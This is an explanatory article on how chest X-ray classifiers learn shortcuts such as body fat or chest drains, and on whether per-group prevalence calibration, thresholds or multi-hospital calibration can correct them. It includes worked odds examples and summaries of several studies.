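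This is an extreme case, because a network predicting beer drinking can learn only shortcuts. A network for heart failure can use the heart itself, but it could also use sex, age or the type of X-ray machine. Müller and Berens acknowledge that controlling one confounder doesn't rule out others, so a developer who has trained a network not to use fat should repeat the error analysis for the other recorded attributes as well as for fat.

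## Whether calibration removes the shortcut

A developer can also calibrate a trained network's probabilities without changing the network itself. Calibration adjusts the probabilities until they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the patients who score 0.9 have the disease. One unusual form of calibration can remove the upward bias that a skewed training set gives to obese patients' scores. However, it can't train a network to recognise the disease. Its main test also involved chest drains rather than fat.

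### A different starting point for each group

In the first invented hospital, 80% of obese patients and 20% of lean ones have the disease. A network can lower its loss there by starting from a different probability for each group, then adjusting it for the appearance of the heart and lungs. At a hospital where the two groups have equal disease rates, its scores will be too high for obese patients and too low for lean ones. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) argues that these starting probabilities cause the error, so a developer can correct them without changing the network's features.

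Earlier theory explains why a network would learn separate starting points without anyone asking it to. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that ordinary training tends to calibrate scores within each group. For a loss based on squared errors, their bound is:

average calibration error within groups ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

The excess loss is the network's loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows both the image and the patient's group. If the excess is 0.0001, the average error is at most 0.04. The bound is not very informative for a network that is far from ideal, which may well be the case for one trained on a few hundred X-rays.

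### Correcting the odds

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Among patients in one fat group:

P(disease | image) = P(image | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(image)

P(healthy | image) = P(image | healthy) × P(healthy) ÷ P(image)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(image) and leaves:

odds after the scan = likelihood ratio × odds before the scan

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among diseased patients of that build than among healthy ones. The odds before the scan come from the group's disease rate. To move a score to a different rate, a developer divides by the old odds and multiplies by the new:

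corrected odds = network's odds × new group odds ÷ old group odds

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives an equivalent formula for a classifier whose training data had the wrong overall disease rate. Kina and Petersen apply the formula to each group separately, adjusting every group to the same disease rate. The table shows this adjustment for two patients from the first invented hospital, using a common rate of 50%.

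| Step | Obese patient | Lean patient |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Network's odds | 9 | 0.67 |
| Old group odds (80% and 20%) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| New group odds (50%) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected probability | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The lean patient now ranks above the obese patient, because the lean patient's image was slightly stronger evidence of disease and most of the obese patient's high score came from the group's disease rate.

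Any other common rate would rank patients in the same order, because it would multiply everyone's odds by the same number. A rate of 50% is convenient because the corrected odds then equal the likelihood ratio. A doctor who has already allowed for the patient's build in estimating the odds can multiply them by this ratio without counting fat twice.

The correction is closely related to reweighting. It divides an obese patient's odds by 4, which is also the ratio of the weights that reweighting gave to healthy and diseased obese patients (2.5 and 0.625). But reweighting acts during training and may change which features the network learns.

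### Two ways to equalise the groups

Kina and Petersen propose one method for use during training and another for afterwards. The first adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × ½ × (spread₁ + spread₀)

Here spread₁ is the standard deviation between the groups' average scores among patients with the disease, and spread₀ is the same for patients without it. The penalty is zero for a perfect classifier and positive if, for example, diseased obese patients average 0.9 and diseased lean patients 0.5. One version computes the averages within each training batch. Another computes them over the whole training set, which helps when a batch lacks some combination of group and disease status. Unless the developer freezes the rest of the network, the penalty also changes the features, so it is partly a training remedy.

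The second method leaves the network unchanged. For each of the two groups, the developer weights the validation patients so that the diseased and the healthy count equally, then fits a separate curve that converts the network's scores into probabilities. Kina and Petersen use beta calibration, a standard family of such curves.

Fitting a curve is safer than applying the odds formula, because the formula assumes that the network has learned the whole difference between the groups. Suppose a network ignored fat and gave an obese patient a probability of 0.69. The formula would divide the odds by 4 and lower the probability to 0.36, correcting for a reliance on fat that didn't exist. A curve fitted to real outcomes should correct only the difference that appears in the data, if there are enough validation patients to measure it.

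### The chest-drain experiments

Kina and Petersen tested both methods on the detection of collapsed lungs, with the chest drain as the shortcut. Classifiers' performance on this task often depends heavily on the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

In the training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of those without a collapsed lung. The researchers used 2,307 training images from the CheXpert collection and 8,460 from SIIM-ACR. For each collection, they tested on 100 images, with 25 for each combination of lung (collapsed or not) and drain (present or absent).

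Like Huang and colleagues, the researchers reported one AUROC for pairs of patients where responding to the shortcut helps and another for pairs where it hurts. The table shows results for ordinary networks on CheXpert before and after recalibration. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are large networks pretrained on other medical images. The researchers froze both and trained only a small classifier on top.

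| Network | Drain helps, before | Drain helps, after | Drain hurts, before | Drain hurts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Recalibrating an ordinary DenseNet raised the harmonic mean of its two AUROCs from 0.37 to 0.73, the best result of any method on that network. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reached 0.56, or 0.62 with recalibration added. Among the methods that act during training, the new penalty did best, followed by an adversarial method. Recalibrating an ordinary network also worked best on SIIM-ACR.

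Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet had kept diagnostic features and that its last layers were the main problem. The original scores already suggested this. The DenseNet scored 0.23 where the drain was misleading, whereas a network that responded only to drains would have scored 0. Recalibration would have left such a network at 0.5 on both measures.

Recalibration worked less cleanly on the two frozen networks, where it seems to have overcorrected. They now did better where relying on the drain should hurt than where it should help, so their scores tended to be higher for patients without drains. The paper doesn't explain this, or why recalibration slightly worsened networks already trained with the new penalty.

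The researchers also computed each AUROC from only about 50 images. They repeated every experiment ten times and report variations as small as 0.002, but those figures measure only the effect of retraining and leave out the much larger uncertainty from testing on so few patients.

The drain labels were also unusually clear-cut. Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector on non-expert labels from *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), then kept only the CheXpert images on which it was most confident. Dropping the doubtful cases is reasonable for drains, but doing the same for fat would exclude the many patients with intermediate amounts.

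### A network that has learned only fat

Correcting the odds multiplies every patient's odds in a group by the same number, so it can't change the order of patients within that group. Applying a separate calibration curve to each group can't change it either, if the curve always rises. If the AUROC among obese patients was 0.5 before either correction, it will be 0.5 afterwards.

In the first invented hospital, the rule that uses only fat would give every obese patient a probability of 0.8 and every lean patient 0.2. Equalising the rates changes both numbers to 0.5. This removes the shortcut, but the classifier can no longer distinguish between patients.

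How well recalibration works depends on how much the network has already learned about the disease. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, warn that a network that overfits to a shortcut won't learn robust features and will be hard to adapt even with calibration. They first train on a balanced version of the loss, then adjust the disease rates.

Neither this correction nor reweighting would have worked on the fully skewed training set that Jabbour and colleagues used. The old odds were infinite in one group and zero in the other, and the set included no healthy obese patients to fit a curve to.

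### Measuring fat when the classifier is in use

With the after-training method, the hospital must measure each new patient's fat or BMI to choose which curve to apply. The penalty used during training requires those measurements only for the training patients.

Because fat is continuous, choosing a curve is harder than it was with drains. A developer could split patients at a BMI of 30, much as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) splits tissue size into "small" and "large" to use group methods. But if two patients with BMIs of 29.9 and 30.1 both scored 0.70, the correction based on the first invented hospital's rates would raise the first patient's score to 0.90 and lower the second's to 0.37.

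Epidemiologists know the problems with dividing a continuous measure into groups. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* lists lost information and biologically implausible steps among the drawbacks. *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* also cautions against the loss of information, though it notes that groups are easier to explain to patients and policy makers.

The developer could avoid the step by fitting a smooth curve of disease rate against BMI in the training data and using its value at each patient's BMI as the old rate. If the rate rose steadily from 20% at a BMI of 20 to 80% at a BMI of 40, a patient at 30 would need no correction, and patients at 29.9 and 30.1 would get almost identical corrections. Nobody appears to have tested this on fat. The curve would be least reliable for very thin and very large patients, since there are few of them to fit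 it to.

Sun and colleagues avoid the need for a measurement at use by training the network to predict the disease and the group together. For fat, it would output four probabilities, one for each combination of obese or lean and diseased or healthy. The software then computes:

corrected probability ∝ network's probability × new share of patients ÷ old share of patients

The software rescales the four results to add up to 1, then adds the two for diseased patients. It uses the network's ability to recognise obesity to choose which correction to make. Sun and colleagues did this with sex, which a simple model could recognise from their X-ray features with an AUROC of 0.97. Jabbour and colleagues' AUROC of 0.91 for obesity suggests that the approach is also feasible for body size, but with more mistakes.

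### Equal rates or the hospital's own rates

Equalising the rates makes sense when the link between fat and disease is an artefact of how the training data were collected. If obese patients really are ill more often, equalising has the same drawback as reweighting, and the hospital should use its own rates in the formula instead.

In a third invented hospital, 60% of obese patients and 30% of lean ones have the disease. The obese patient from the earlier table has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and group odds of 1.5, which give a probability of 0.77. The lean patient's probability is 0.53. The obese patient's is again higher, though by less than before, and this time the disease rates among the hospital's own patients justify the difference.

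Sun and colleagues tested this approach on CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the disease and sex as the linked attribute. They trained on data in which the two were strongly linked and tested on 21 mixtures of patients, from a complete link in one direction to a complete link in the other. The ordinary network got steadily worse as the test patients became less like the training patients. Networks trained to ignore sex did about equally well on every mixture. The adapted networks matched the networks trained to ignore sex when sex and effusion were unrelated, and beat them when the two were linked in either direction.

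This is the main evidence against always equalising. It concerns sex rather than fat, but the reasoning is general. If a group's disease rate is informative at the hospital using the classifier, discarding that information makes the classifier less accurate.

A hospital can calculate its own rates if it has reliable diagnoses. If not, it can estimate them from unlabelled scans with a procedure that Saerens and colleagues describe. The procedure starts with the training rates, corrects each patient's probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new rate, and repeats until the rate settles. In a test on artificial data, they trained a network on equal numbers of cases from two classes, then applied it to a new set in which one class made up only 10%. The procedure estimated that class's share at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the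 true rate. Sun and colleagues used a version that estimates rates for combinations of disease and group from batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images.

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* supports the general approach with results from 30 medical classification tasks. Ignoring a change in disease rates could severely harm calibration and the choice of threshold, and the researchers could estimate the new rates reliably from data. The rate for each fat group is harder to estimate than the hospital-wide rate, because each group has fewer patients.

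### When the images have changed too

All these corrections assume that patients with the same combination of disease and obesity look the same at both hospitals, and that only the shares of the four combinations may differ. Sun and colleagues call this assumption a central weakness of their method.

The assumption that the likelihood ratio stays the same at a new hospital could easily fail when the shortcut is fat. If the new hospital catches heart failure earlier, its obese patients with the disease will have smaller hearts than such patients in the training data. A new scanner could also reduce the extra noise in large patients' images. In either case, the old likelihood ratio would be wrong, and adjusting the disease rates could not correct it.

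*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method that makes the opposite assumption, that the appearance of the images has changed and the disease rate has stayed about the same. If obese patients' scores rose after a hospital replaced its scanner and changed its referral policy in the same month, the two methods would give conflicting corrections. The researchers who developed the method for changes in image appearance advise against using it automatically when the cause of the change is unknown.

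*Against reflexive recalibration* makes the same criticism of medical risk scores in general. One of its examples is the Framingham heart disease model, which overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the model's averages with those of the new groups but didn't discuss why it had been wrong. A developer who found that a classifier overestimated heart failure in obese patients could make the same mistake by recalibrating it without looking for the cause, which might be wrong labels and not a shortcut.

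### Why ordinary calibration is no substitute

Developers more often calibrate a classifier by fitting one curve to all patients. If the curve always rises, it doesn't change how patients are ranked. It can make the probabilities more accurate on average, but a patient ranked too high because of fat will still be ranked too high.

A good calibration plot isn't evidence against a shortcut either. In the first invented hospital, the fat-only rule is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the patients it scores at 0.8 have the disease and 20% of those it scores at 0.2 do. It is also calibrated within each fat group. Liu and colleagues mention this kind of predictor, which outputs only the group average, as a pathological case. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that the best possible predictor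 for the training data is already calibrated in every group that can be defined from the image. That predictor uses fat if fat is visible in the image and predicts the label.

Ordinary calibration within each group can make a classifier's scores depend on fat when they previously did not. Suppose a classifier that ignores fat gives an obese patient and a lean patient 0.69 each, and both images have a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Calibrating each group to its true rate in the first invented hospital would change the obese patient's score to 0.90 and the lean patient's to 0.36. Kina and Petersen's method instead deliberately makes the probabilities wrong for the training hospital so that the groups become comparable.

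Choosing a separate threshold for each group changes who counts as positive but not the scores, so a doctor who reads the probabilities will see the same ranking as before. *FairREAD* (2024), a method for making image classifiers fairer, picks the threshold in each group that brings sensitivity and specificity closest together. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) describes two chest X-ray models that had identical ranked scores but missed different shares of diseased patients because the researchers had set their thresholds by different rules.

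Thresholds and corrected odds can lead to the same decisions in one case. Flagging obese patients above 0.8 and lean patients above 0.2 on the original scores is equivalent to equalising the rates at 50% and flagging everyone above 0.5. But a developer who chooses thresholds from error rates has no particular reason to arrive at 0.8 and 0.2.

When the scores are already right for the hospital's own patients, separate thresholds can do harm. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that if scores are calibrated in every group, the threshold that minimises the cost of errors is the same for all of them:

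threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2 for both obese and lean patients. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) explains that calibration within each group is useful because one threshold then corresponds to a similar true risk in every group.

### Calibration across several hospitals

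Checking calibration separately at several hospitals can reveal an unstable shortcut. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of patients who all score 0.9. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose link with the disease varies between hospitals.

Pooling the patients from the two invented hospitals hides the problem. The disease affects 80% of obese patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Across both hospitals, it affects 65% of obese patients and 35% of lean ones. A classifier that predicted 65% for every obese patient and 35% for every lean one would therefore look perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, even though its predictions would be wrong for both groups at each hospital.

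Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated at every training hospital must give no weight to unstable features. The classifier must be linear, meaning it adds up weighted features and then converts the total into a probability. The features must follow bell curves among diseased patients and among healthy ones, and the overall disease rate must be the same at every hospital. There must be more than twice as many hospitals as unstable features, and the hospitals must differ enough from one another. If a single measure of fat were the only unstable feature, three hospitals could be enough.

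Real image networks don't meet these conditions, and Wald and colleagues describe the theorem more as motivation for their methods than as a full justification. They tried three methods: choosing the model with the lowest average calibration error across hospitals, fitting one curve that minimises the error at the worst hospital, and adding a penalty for miscalibration at each hospital to the training loss.

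On microscope slides of possible tumours, an ordinary network was 66.7% accurate at a hospital it had not seen. Fitting a curve to either the pooled patients or the worst hospital raised this to 71.2%, and training with the penalty raised it to 75.8%. Some of these gains may be luck, as the ordinary network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. The curves can't have removed a shortcut from the network's ranking of patients, since each applied to all patients alike, but the penalty could have, because it was used to retrain the network's top layers.

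Unlike prevalence calibration, this approach doesn't require measuring fat, but it does require labelled scans from several hospitals where the link between fat and disease differs. If obesity raised the risk of heart failure by the same amount at every hospital, a classifier could use fat instead of features of the heart and still pass the test, because it could be calibrated at all of them.
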